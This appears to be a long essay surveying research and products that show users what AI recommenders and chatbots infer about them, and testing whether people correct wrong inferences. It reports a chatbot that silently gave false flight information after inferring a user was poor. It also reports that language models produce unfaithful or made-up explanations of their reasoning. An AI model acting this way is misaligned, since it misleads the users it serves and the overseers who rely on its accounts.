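Filtering a phrase out of the profile also doesn't stop the rest of the recommender from learning from what people watch, so someone could keep getting diet videos and have no "diet" entry to suppress. CLEAR applies the same checks to interests that users type in and shows an error when it rejects one. That makes sense for additions, but a filter that also rejected requests to see less of a sensitive topic would block the corrections people may need most.

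The best evidence on how people react to such entries comes from a small study in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner, which shows a chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a panel beside the conversation. Users can override an estimate and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while choosing an outfit, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan.

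Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants rated their wish to see the panel at 6.1 out of 7 on average. One said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Correcting an inference can also be unpleasant. Another participant pointed out that a poorer user might have to mark their own status as "low". All the participants had degrees and most had a background in science or technology, so the study provides little evidence about people with more to lose from these inferences.

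The study does show how hiding an inference can harm users. When one participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and then set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the same change it said there were no direct flights. Without the panel, someone the chatbot had wrongly classed as poor would have received false information without knowing why.

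Hiding an entry may not keep it private. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider could form hypotheses about a hidden profile from the choices an assistant makes for its user.

A system could avoid the problem by not using sensitive inferences at all, but this is hard to guarantee with language models. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) finds that these models represent race and ethnicity in distributed form, mixed with features for geography, language and culture, so there is no single value to delete.

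A system can also show the effect of an inference instead of the trait. "Planning for a tight budget" is easier to read than "low socioeconomic status", and the traveller can tell at once whether it suits this trip. But designers can write such labels only for effects they know about, and Chen and colleagues hadn't expected the shortened holiday.

### Whether the display matches what the system uses

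Fidelity is the extent to which a display shows what the system actually uses. A profile can have low fidelity even if it describes the person accurately. CLEAR shows people only the top of a longer list of interests that its recommender uses. The recommender also has its own numerical representations, which Guo and colleagues don't claim to expose. The interests that passed grounding matched only 54.4% of the events in people's histories, and the recommender can also learn from the other events.

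CLEAR ranks entries partly by the strength of the evidence, so the entries that people never see are probably the shakier ones. Suppose a profile contains "jazz", which is 95% likely to be right and drives 20% of recommendations, and "golf", which is 60% likely to be right and drives 5%. The expected share of recommendations based on a mistake is 0.05 × 20% = 1% for jazz and 0.40 × 5% = 2% for golf. Checking golf is therefore more useful, but ranking by evidence puts jazz first. A list of only doubtful guesses would make the system look incompetent, so a designer might add two or three of them under a heading such as "We're less sure about these".

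Designers can also try to build in fidelity by having the recommender work from the readable profile. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, explain why few systems do this. Numerical representations work well for finding items but are hard to interpret, while readable profiles are hard to tune for good recommendations. Their method trains readable profiles towards the same recommendation objectives as numerical representations.

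*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the text itself to represent the user. Its software describes each film trailer, song or product photo in words, merges the descriptions into a profile and converts the profile into 1,024 numbers. A conventional recommender, trained on which items people choose, then scores the catalogue. The words therefore determine the ranking, but how they do so depends on what the recommender learned in training.

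When a person has a history of choices, the software can replace the text with numbers computed directly from that history. This makes its recommendations more accurate, but the profile on the screen then no longer produces the ranking.

### Reading a language model's inferences about its user

A chatbot may have no stored profile to display, only inferences about the user in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Asking the chatbot what it has assumed is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) simulates an assistant that picks up someone's beliefs from their emails, messages and notes, and finds that its reasoning can leave out a preference that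 the answer follows.

Chen and colleagues read the activations directly with probes, which are simple classifiers. They used Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. For each category, such as "female", a probe multiplies 5,120 activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here x stands for the activations, θ for the weights, and σ for a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To take a reading, the software adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe at the end.

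The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or status. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With real participants, the panel's accuracy averaged 78% after six turns. Across all turns, the panel was right more often about men (70%) than about women (59%), so women had more errors to correct.

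A panel can accurately show what a chatbot has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong, and that is when the user needs to see it. One man, for example, found that the panel listed him as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

It is less clear whether the probes generally reveal what the model has inferred. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of the same role-played conversations, with no access to the language model. The classifier's accuracy was 92% to 98%, statistically matching the probes. Because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, a probe could score that well by picking up cues in the text, whether or not the model had drawn any conclusion about the user. Garg's result doesn't rule out such inferences, but it means the probes' accuracy isn't enough to establish them.

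Chen and colleagues also have evidence that Garg's comparison does not undermine. They shifted the chatbot's activations in the direction of a probe's weights and checked whether its answers changed to match. When they used the probes that produce the panel's readings, another language model could tell which answer went with which setting for 80% to 93% of questions. With a second set of probes, trained for control, the range was 93% to 100%. So these directions can influence what the chatbot writes, but this is weaker evidence that they were influencing it at the values shown on the panel before anyone intervened.

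In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to capture what a model has inferred about a user, whether or not it is true. They give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their education or continent. They then compress the model's activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers can then be read, or changed to alter what the model infers.

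The researchers trained the method largely on real conversations and jailbreak prompts, and their results suggest that the training data matters a great deal. Probes trained on messages that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained with the new method scored about 0.7. TalkTuner's probes were also trained on conversations full of cues, which may be partly why they did worse with real people.

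Even this method shows only what a model outputs when asked about the user. A model might infer a person's income when prompted but never use that inference when helping with a recipe. However, Holmov and colleagues give examples in which changing the 128 numbers alters a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, so at least some of these inferences can affect ordinary answers.

Their results also show that editing one attribute can change others. In one of the three models they tested, changing a single attribute switched 78% of the answers about it, but also 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. A user who corrected their age on a panel like TalkTuner's might unknowingly change what the chatbot assumes about their education. The panel would have to remeasure every attribute after each edit and highlight any that had changed.

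## Placing the display where people will see it

A panel that updates after every edit helps only the people who have it open. The display's location determines when people come across an inference and whether they can see its effect at that moment. If "prioritizes cost" appears above a list of hotels, people can look down the list to see its effect, which they would have to imagine if they read it in a settings menu.

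The table compares four placements. Instagram, Meta's photo and video app, has tried or is testing something close to each.

| Placement | When the person meets the inference | Is its effect visible then? | Closest Instagram example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile page | When they go looking for it | No, the recommendations are on another screen | The Your Algorithm page |
| Statement above a ranked list | Each time they open the list | Yes, across the whole list | Topic buttons at the top of Explore |
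| Label on an item | When the inference brings in an item | Yes, but only for that item | "From Running" on a post |
| Question during use | When the system chooses to ask | Only if the relevant items are on screen or the answer changes them at once | Conversational prompts, an experiment in June 2026 |

A profile page shows many entries together, so it is the best place to notice a duplicate or a missing interest. But people have to decide to visit it, and by then they may not remember which posts annoyed them.

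Labels tend to show people the entries that currently affect their recommendations most, so they can notice those mistakes without having to search. Suppose a mistaken interest accounts for 5% of someone's recommendations and the app labels every post it brings in. If they scroll past 40 posts, the chance of seeing that label at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. For an interest behind 0.5% of recommendations, it is about 18%.

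However, a system can also leave items out because of an inference, and it can't label an item it doesn't show. For example, when TalkTuner's chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii, users would not have learned from a "good value" label on the connecting flights that the direct ones had been left out.

Priorities seem best shown in a statement above the list. A feed can recommend a video about running because of a single interest, but every hotel's position depends on the weight given to cost, so that preference describes the whole list. A control beside the line "ranked for someone who prioritizes cost" would let the traveller change the weight and watch the hotels move. The space above the list fits only one or two entries, which is enough for a hotel search but not for a feed that draws on dozens of interests. This argument rests on how rankings work, since the recent studies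 of placement tested feeds and none of their participants had to judge a displayed trade-off.

A question can target an entry the system is unsure about, such as whether someone still wants wedding videos. It also interrupts them.

### Instagram's Your Algorithm

Your Algorithm began as a profile page. Instagram tested it with a limited number of users in October 2025 and launched it in the United States that December for Reels, the app's short-video feed. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), people tap an icon in the corner of the Reels screen to see a summary of the interests the software infers they care about most. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or type in a new one.

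Tapping an interest brings up example videos, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users*. People can therefore check what a label such as "street style" covers before deciding whether it describes them. They can also share their interests with followers, which gives them a reason to open the page. But some may edit the list to impress their friends, which would also change their recommendations.

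In April 2026 Instagram extended the tool to Explore, its page for discovering new posts, where people can add or remove interests using topic buttons at the top. In June the tool reached the main feed. An edit made in Reels, Explore or the main feed now applies to all three. When the app recommends a post in the feed because of a listed interest, it adds a label such as "From Running". People can tap the label to see related posts or update the preference. In its instructions, Instagram still directs people to the icon in Reels or Explore, so those who mostly read the main feed may first learn of the tool from these labels.

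How much a label reveals depends on what triggers it. Guo and colleagues explain that Meta's system distinguishes the source of a recommendation from the interest it matches. A running video can match someone's interest in running even though the ordinary recommender picked it for another reason, perhaps because similar users liked it. A label based on the source would show why the post is there, while one based on the match would show only that the post is about running, even though the post might well have appeared without the entry for running.

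Later in June, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed prototypes that put the controls closer to the posts. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes a pull-down gesture that opens the tool from the main feed, a swipe-up prompt on individual Reels, and buttons under each Reel for seeing more or fewer like it. Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) describes conversational prompts that would let people refine their recommendations without naming a topic. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas might not work. The buttons under each Reel collect item feedback, so they will be as ambiguous as "Not interested" unless the app shows what it inferred from each press.

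Moving the controls doesn't change which preferences people can express with them. When Instagram brought the tool to the main feed, Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that a request for more posts from followed accounts returned "no results found". The most popular comments on Mosseri's post about the prototypes made the same request. Mosseri has said that only a vocal minority wants a return to chronological feeds. However many of them there are, these users have a clear preference about their recommendations that they can't express through a list of topics.

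### Spotify, TikTok and ChatGPT

Spotify's Taste Profile describes a listener's habits in sentences. In an example from Spotify, it describes someone as starting to explore 1990s alternative rock. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) described it in September as a feature for eligible Premium subscribers.

Listeners reach Spotify's Taste Profile by tapping their profile picture, and correct it by describing the change they want in a box headed "Tell us more". According to Spotify's *Taste Profile* help page, the profile and the home screen recommendations may take a few minutes to update. Listeners therefore make the edit on one screen and see its effect later on another, where they have to remember what was there before.

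The profile also can't apply explicit rules such as "never show". A parent whose recommendations are full of nursery rhymes can ask for fewer, or exclude particular tracks and playlists from the profile, but can't ban nursery rhymes.

TikTok's Manage Topics lets people ask for more or less of about a dozen general categories, according to *Instagram’s new ‘Your Algorithm’ tool gives you more control over the Reels*. The list isn't personalized, so it reveals little about what TikTok has inferred. Meta's *User Control* page lists a similar control on Threads, its text-based network, where people can build a custom feed around chosen topics or accounts. These tools can improve a feed, but they don't help people find wrong inferences.

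Chatbots have no feed to label, so the display usually has to go in the settings or beside the conversation. In 2025 ChatGPT had a settings page where users could read the memories it had saved about them and delete any they didn't want. From April of that year it could also draw on past conversations, but the list of saved memories didn't show what it took from those conversations. A user could check the list, find nothing wrong, and still get an answer based on an inference they had never seen. TalkTuner kept its panel beside the conversation, so people didn't have to open the settings, but a phone has little room for such a panel.

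### How many people find the display

For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American adults who used Facebook and directed them to the page listing the interests and traits the company had assigned to them for advertising. Of these users, 74% said they hadn't known the list existed.

That result concerns an advertising page in 2018, and Instagram's icon is probably easier to find. But putting a control near the content doesn't guarantee that people will notice it. Many of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know about YouTube's "Not interested" button, even though it is in a menu attached to each recommended video. People can read a "From Running" label, by contrast, without opening anything.

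Meta does not appear to have published how many people open or edit Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues report that for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest, content matching such interests made up at least 5% of their recommendations. This figure doesn't measure use, because it covers only people who had already declared an interest and doesn't show what share of users they were. Spotify's help page gives no usage figures for Taste Profile either.

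Social Media Today predicts that most people will never use Instagram's controls, because they have ignored privacy and feed settings in the past. That may be right, but the article gives no usage data. Instagram is promoting the tool through Algo Confessions, a series in which celebrities explain how to add and remove topics. It launched the series in Australia, the first country outside the United States, in September 2026, according to *Шефът на Инстаграм*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

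If platforms publish figures, they should count people who saw an entry separately from people who edited one, because someone who reads an entry and agrees with it has checked the inference but won't appear in the editing statistics.

### Letting the software start the conversation

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* tested a version of the fourth placement. The researchers built RED-REC, a program that comments on what someone has been browsing, as in "Your feed is about 75% food and fashion", and offers a few clickable ways to change the feed.

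They began with a formative study of 12 people aged 21 to 32 who used the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu or Douyin every day. Each participant ranked three cards showing different levels of initiative:

- The software analyses the feed only when the user presses a button.
- It comments without being asked, after the user has browsed for several minutes.
- It comments after every refresh or long scroll.

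Nine of the 12 participants ranked the middle level first. One saw no point in the button because they might as well search, and another compared constant comments to having someone look over their shoulder. Familiarity may have influenced the ranking, since participants had just spent half an hour using a prototype set to the middle level and had to imagine the other two.

Participants also wanted the software to take more initiative when they were passing time on a commute than when they were comparing products before a purchase. Someone choosing a laptop or a hotel may therefore be especially unwilling to answer questions about their priorities, which is another reason to show the inference in a line above the list.

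The researchers then ran a lab study with 28 people. Half used the program with its opening comment. The other half had the same chat panel, but it showed only "How can I help you?" until they typed something. Seven of those 14 opened the panel in the first five minutes. Of the seven who didn't, four later said they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. When the participants had a search bar instead, 71% used it within five minutes.

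Half is a low rate for a lab, where the researchers had just told participants to use any tools in the interface if they wanted different content, a reminder people at home don't get. All 14 participants in the other group engaged with the program, but the researchers note that this was by design, because the program started the exchange.

The opening comment didn't seem to make people feel less in control. Those who got it rated their control at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who didn't. But with only 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

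RED-REC also had an easier task than most profiles would. The researchers had filled about 80% of each feed with two or three categories, so a comment about repetition was bound to be right, and participants could confirm it by scrolling. A profile entry such as "You prioritize cost" is a claim about the person, and an unprompted claim like that is more annoying when it's wrong. RED-REC sometimes commented on the person as well as the feed, telling participants that they tended to pause on travel posts. One participant was surprised because they hadn't noticed this habit.

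### Controls in the feed and in the settings

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people, mostly students and technology or design workers, while they explored a mock-up of TikTok with new controls in the settings and in the feed.

Few participants had explored the settings of the apps they already used. Three hadn't expected the settings to help, two had struggled to find them, and one hadn't known they existed. Better placement would help the last three, but the first three would need a reason to believe that an edit will change anything.

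Eight participants wanted guidance to appear while they browsed, so they wouldn't have to hunt through menus for it, and six suggested a tutorial for new users. Four proposed occasional prompts. Another participant suggested a pop-up asking whether people were satisfied with their current recommendations, which would reach them when they had a complaint in mind.

The mock-up also put a coloured icon on every post. Hovering over it showed which kind of data had contributed most to the recommendation, such as the user's demographics or past interactions. Four participants liked the icon because it showed the effect of their adjustments, but another thought it would be a nuisance while browsing. Participants suggested showing the breakdown only after someone likes a post, or collecting it into a monthly or annual summary. Either would reduce the clutter, but a summary would not appear next to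 the post that made someone want an explanation.

Making a display prominent can backfire if people can't edit it. One feature, the Data Diary, logged how a user's actions had changed their recommendations. Five participants found it informative, five felt watched, and five complained that it gave them no way to act on what they saw. One participant warned that a display people can't edit may make them feel more watched. A company that moves its inferences from the settings into the feed should move the editing controls there too.

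On average, participants rated the recommenders they already used at 2.95 out of 5 for transparency and 2.77 for control. They rated the mock-up at 4.63 and 4.51. This comparison is biased toward the mock-up, because participants had long experience with the real products, while the mock-up had no working recommender that could fail to reflect their edits.

The one feature each participant chose to keep may be a better guide to what they would use. Seven chose a control that mixes random content into the feed, and seven a set of modes for purposes such as focusing or relaxing. Neither feature displays an inference. If people are more interested in changing a feed than in reading about themselves, they may pay more attention to an inference when it appears beside a control they already use. On a hotel site, "prioritizes cost" could go next to the menu for sorting by price.

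## Testing whether people catch and fix wrong inferences

Putting an inference where people will see it helps only if they notice when it is wrong and fix it. Suppose a booking site wrongly lists a traveller as someone who "prioritizes cost". The mistake remains unless the traveller gets through five steps:

1. Opening the display
2. Reading the entry
3. Recognising it as wrong
4. Editing it
5. Editing it correctly, so that the new entry is truer than the old one

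A count of edits doesn't show at which step users fail to correct a wrong inference. For example, if half of users open the display, 80% of those read a wrong entry, half of those recognise the mistake, half of those edit it, and 80% of the edits are right, then only 8% of users correct the entry. Getting everyone to open the display could raise this to 16%, while an editing tool that made every edit right would raise it only to 10%. A designer who knew only the 8% figure might spend months on the editing tool.

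Server logs can record who opened a page and who changed it. Researchers who want to measure whether people recognize wrong inferences have to either ask them what they noticed or know in advance which entries are wrong.

### The MovieLens field study

In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an editable, AI-written profile on MovieLens, a working film recommendation site. They first surveyed users about the site's existing ratings page. The 266 people who completed the survey generally found the page useful for understanding their tastes but less useful for understanding their recommendations, and many asked for short AI-written descriptions.

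The trial ran for eight weeks in spring 2025 and covered 1,775 active users, who had each logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2024. A pop-up announced the new page, and a button on the home page led to it. On the page, users could edit separate summaries of their recent likes, long-term likes and long-term dislikes.

For the long-term summaries, the software took the top and bottom quarters of each person's ratings and collected the tags that MovieLens users had attached to those films. It grouped the tags into up to five clusters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a sentence about each. The summary of recent likes was based on the genres, actors, directors, years and languages of films the person rated highly in the past year. When someone added enough new ratings, the software rewrote the summaries, taking any edits into account.

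Over the eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited a summary at least once, and 96 of them edited more than once. The researchers sorted the edits using a numerical measure of how similar in meaning the old and new text were. Users deleted or heavily changed over half of the statements about dislikes, kept nearly two-thirds of those about long-term likes, and often reworded those about recent likes. These shares cover only the summaries of people who chose to edit, and those people probably found more wrong with their summaries than other users did.

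The dislikes fared badly even though the summaries had passed a check. Three researchers compared 100 randomly chosen sets of summaries with the clusters behind them and judged 98% faithful. But the check tested only whether each sentence matched its cluster, and a cluster could describe someone's taste poorly. For example, Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton and Michael Moore seem to have little in common except a first name, but one sentence reported a dislike of films starring any of them.

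The method may also have inferred dislikes that people didn't have. Everyone has a lowest quarter of ratings, including people who enjoy nearly everything they watch. If someone had rated 40 films and disliked three, the method would infer their dislikes from their ten lowest-rated films, at least seven of which they didn't dislike. Sun and colleagues confirmed that most users had a clear gap between their top and bottom quarters, but people don't necessarily want to avoid films they rate well below their favourites.

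Other entries matched a user's history but were wrong about their preferences. One user's recent ratings suggested a strong interest in comedy, drama and action. The user replaced the whole summary, explaining that they had been looking for easygoing films because they were watching with a girlfriend who disliked complicated plots and fantasy worlds.

After the trial, the researchers invited all 216 editors to take a survey, and 26 completed it. On average they were only moderately satisfied and said the page did little to help them understand their preferences. Some complained of overly specific conclusions drawn from a few ratings, or of directors they had never heard of. One called the model "a global averaging calculator". With so few replies, all from editors, the survey can't show how common these complaints were.

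The study also leaves most of the five steps unmeasured. Sun and colleagues describe the 1,559 people who made no edits as having read and reflected on their summaries, but they don't report how many opened the page. The share of readers who made an edit would be 12% if all 1,775 users opened it, but 43% if only 500 did. Some non-editors may have read every line and agreed with it. The researchers also didn't assess whether the edits made the summaries more accurate, so the count of edits could include false corrections.

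Edits changed only later versions of the summary, not the recommendations, which may have discouraged people from editing further. But these users were keen film raters who had just seen a pop-up about the feature, so fewer people might edit at all on an ordinary service.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that editing changed how people used the site. People who edited once viewed 226% more films than those who didn't edit, but editors had already been logging in and rating more before the trial. After the researchers adjusted for past behaviour, how often people edited (never, once or repeatedly) explained about 2% of the variation in films viewed and under 1% on their other measures. Editing may not explain even that much, because someone who was especially keen on films that spring would probably both watch more and take more interest in the profile. The researchers also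 credit editing with more varied viewing, but in their results one-time editors viewed a narrower range of films than non-editors, and repeat editors did not differ from non-editors.

Heavy editing peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the summaries were coming to match how users saw themselves. The same pattern would appear if people had fixed what bothered them most and lost interest, or had given up.

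A five-page version, *Productively Wrong*, appeared in June 2026 at UMAP, a conference on user modelling. It argues that an imperfect summary can be useful because correcting it makes people think about their tastes. The 2025 paper's main evidence is how four users described themselves before and after the trial. Three became more specific, while the fourth went from a general account to naming two films. That's a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but a mistake can prompt people to reflect only if they notice it.

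### Entries that fit almost anyone

People may keep an entry because it is too vague to be wrong. According to Colby College's *The Barnum Effect* (2018), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test in 1949 and returned a "personalized" description a week later. Every student got the same text, taken largely from an astrology book sold at newsstands. As Dickson and Kelly recount in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, the students rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average, and only five rated it below 4.

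Language models easily write sentences that reveal nothing about the user. One of MovieLens's sample entries about what a user likes reads "Movies that have received Oscar nominations are typically recognized for outstanding acting and storytelling". Hardly anyone would bother to delete that. The entries about dislikes named particular actors and themes, so they were easier to reject. The difference in how people edited likes and dislikes may therefore come partly from how specific the entries were and partly from people's readiness to accept flattering descriptions.

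Researchers can test whether people accept inferred preferences regardless of accuracy by mixing entries from a stranger's profile into each person's own. If people accept 85% of their own entries and 70% of the stranger's, most of that acceptance isn't due to accurate inference.

People also find invented claims convincing when they believe software produced them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants read fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, which the researchers attributed to AI, astrology or a personality test. They generally found all three convincing, and rated the AI and personality versions about equally. A thesis on the same effect, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports that positive predictions seemed more valid, personal and useful than negative ones.

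Some people defend a display even after testing it. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) gave 12 people a meter that supposedly measured the emotion in their writing as they typed, but actually moved at random. Many tried to test it, yet the median rating was "slightly accurate". Participants made excuses for the meter when it fell as they wrote something happy, and three wrote as if it might be detecting feelings they hadn't put into words. One participant's tests convinced them that the meter was wrong, but they still said it had met their expectations. A sample of 12 is too small to show how common this is, but it does suggest that a traveller could accept a wrong inference such as "you secretly prefer cheap hotels" even after doubting it at first.

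Explaining how a system reached an inference doesn't reliably help people catch errors. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) showed people how a working emotion detector reached its readings. The explanation made the detector seem more accurate to some people and less accurate to others. Explanations may also be false, and Fostiropoulos and colleagues cite user studies in which people often couldn't tell when a language model had made up its explanation.

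More precise questions may help people catch wrong inferences, because "Is this right?" could mean either "Does this label describe what you watched?" or "Do you want to see more of it?" *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) showed people three videos from their watch history with an AI-written label, then asked separately how closely the label summarised the videos and how interested they were in seeing more. Over 80% said the label fit very or extremely closely, while 71% were strongly interested in seeing more.

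That survey also found four main sources of dissatisfaction: missing interests, interests inferred from sporadic activity, outdated interests and repetitive labels. A test should also show people the whole profile, so that it catches missing or repeated interests.

### Failing to notice, or failing to object

People may not object when an option they rejected is presented as the one they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected at the time to only 13% of the swaps. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

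Moral attitudes are a closer comparison for entries about values. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A trick clipboard then reversed two of the statements that participants went on to discuss. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale internet surveillance by governments should be forbidden might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted.

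Participants corrected about 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching the changes. Participants were better at catching reversals of statements they had rated more extremely, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale.

Detection rates vary widely between experiments. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowd workers chose the better of two AI-written answers and were then asked to explain their choice. They caught only 9% of the 200 cases in which the answers had been swapped, and 39 workers missed all four swaps they saw. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of altered questionnaire answers. The crowd workers were judging unfamiliar text and couldn't see the two answers side by side when explaining their choice, so their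 result probably exaggerates how easily people would miss a false statement about themselves.

Some of these people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped participants' choices between colour photographs, then told them about the trick and asked them to identify the affected trials. The 41 participants had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% of them afterwards and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other trials. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they hadn't mentioned.

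With faces instead of photographs, 23 participants objected to 60% of swaps and later identified 43%. They failed to identify some swaps they had objected to, so a later memory test can also understate what people noticed.

The participants' reasons for saying nothing matter for profile design. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many who objected only some of the time thought they had pressed the wrong key or the software had made an error. A traveller who sees "prioritizes cost" might likewise assume that they once ticked a box, or that the label has a technical meaning. Asking "Did we get this right?" beside the entry would give them a reason to answer.

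None of these experiments placed a false priority in a profile written by software. People may reject a program's claim more readily than an answer they believe they gave, or they may defer to it, as some did to the random meter.

### When an edit is the wrong edit

People can recognise a problem without knowing which entry to change. In *Hypothetical Recommendation*, Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) had 129 crowd workers update their old film profiles, which were made up of rated titles. Participants mostly changed ratings, usually by no more than one point out of five. They deleted films least often, about one for every three they added.

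Some participants saw their recommendations change after each edit. In a subgroup of 21 of them, each deletion reduced the error in predicted ratings by more than 4% on average. Among 27 comparable participants without live updates, deletions did not reduce the error and may have increased it, probably because only people with live updates could trace a bad recommendation to the film that caused it. These subgroups were small, and the researchers had already excluded many people who made too few edits.

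Live updates also seemed to make people overconfident. Participants who had them rated the recommendations as 16% more accurate after editing, although the average error hadn't changed. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.075), but it is a reason not to judge corrections by asking people whether they worked, especially since edits made recommendations worse in some news experiments.

### A test with planted errors

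Researchers can measure corrections directly by adding entries they know to be false. The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose 200 users each see ten entries, two of them false, and can delete any they like. Suppose they delete 40% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones. The second column of figures applies the same deletion rates to profiles in which only 5% of entries are false.

| | 20% of entries false | 5% of entries false |
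|---|---|---|
| False entries shown | 400 | 100 |
| True entries shown | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| False entries deleted | 160 | 40 |
| True entries deleted | 80 | 95 |
| Share of entries that are true, before | 80% | 95% |
| Share of entries that are true, after | 86% | 97% |
| Share of deletions that were corrections | 67% | 30% |

In the first case, editing works fairly well. Users remove two false entries for every true one, and the profile's precision rises from 80% (1,600 of 2,000 entries) to about 86% (1,520 of 1,760). In the second, the same users delete entries at the same rates but remove more than twice as many true entries as false ones.

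Precision rises in both cases, as it always does when people delete a larger share of the false entries than of the true ones. A company that reported only precision would miss the loss of true entries. In the second case, the deletions are worthwhile only if keeping a false entry does at least 2.4 times as much harm as losing a true one (95/40).

If users delete 40% of false entries and 5% of true ones, they remove equal numbers of each when the false share, f, is about 11% (0.40f = 0.05(1 − f)). Meta's users judged roughly that share of their displayed interests inaccurate. Real deletion rates could be much better or worse than these invented ones, but the calculation shows why results from a test with 20% planted errors can't be applied directly to a profile with fewer errors. Researchers should measure both deletion rates and then recalculate for the real share of errors. Even the recalculated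 result may be optimistic, because people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them.

The test also depends on the "true" entries being true. If they come from software, some will be wrong. If 11.5% of the 1,600 supposedly true entries in the first case (184) were wrong, all 80 deletions could be legitimate corrections. A safer approach is to use preferences that participants stated in an earlier session, and to ask about each deletion afterwards, since their tastes may have changed.

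Choosing the false entries is harder, because real mistakes usually have some support in the person's history. Almost anyone would spot "opera" in their profile if they had never played any. A more realistic false entry would be an interest the person dropped a year ago, or one taken from somebody with similar habits. To create a false priority, researchers could reverse a trade-off the person had already made, for instance by showing "prefers the cheapest flight" to someone who said they would pay $100 to avoid a change of planes.

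Planting too many wrong inferences would alert participants to the test. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants caught 35% of the first alterations to their ratings and 47% of the third. Grassi and colleagues also found that people objected more as the swaps went on. To avoid this, a study could plant one error per person and recruit more people.

With 400 planted entries, the 40% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The margin could grow to seven if each user tended to catch both planted errors or neither, as Wu's results suggest some would.

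To find out at which step people fail to correct errors, the researchers could log who opens the profile and how long each entry stays on screen. At the end, they could show everyone the original entries and ask which were wrong. Someone who points out a planted error they had left alone probably recognised it earlier without acting, although some people will recognise it only when asked. The researchers could let some participants reword entries as well as delete them, then compare the new wording with what each person had said before to test whether the corrections are accurate.

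### Whether it is fair to plant errors

Secretly planting an error in a profile deceives people about themselves, and they may come to believe the error. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's choices between faces, which influenced their later choices, or reversed their answers to political questions, which shifted their voting intentions. Yet Wu says the swaps in the paper's own study posed no foreseeable harm. That is easier to accept for opinions about unfamiliar AI-written answers than for a profile, because someone told that they care mostly about price might start to shop that way.

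The choice-blindness researchers obtained consent before their experiments and explained the deception afterwards. Wu let participants withdraw their data, and none did. Hall and colleagues showed people how the trick clipboard worked, which probably made it easier to believe that the answers weren't theirs. A profile study should likewise list each planted entry, because a general notice that "some entries were inaccurate" would leave people wondering which ones.

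Researchers need to take further precautions when the profile they are testing affects a real service. They should keep planted entries out of recommendations and advertising, delete them when the session ends, and restore any true entries that participants removed by mistake and want back. They should not plant claims about health, sexuality, debt or other sensitive matters, even though the results then won't show how people respond to the errors that could hurt them most.

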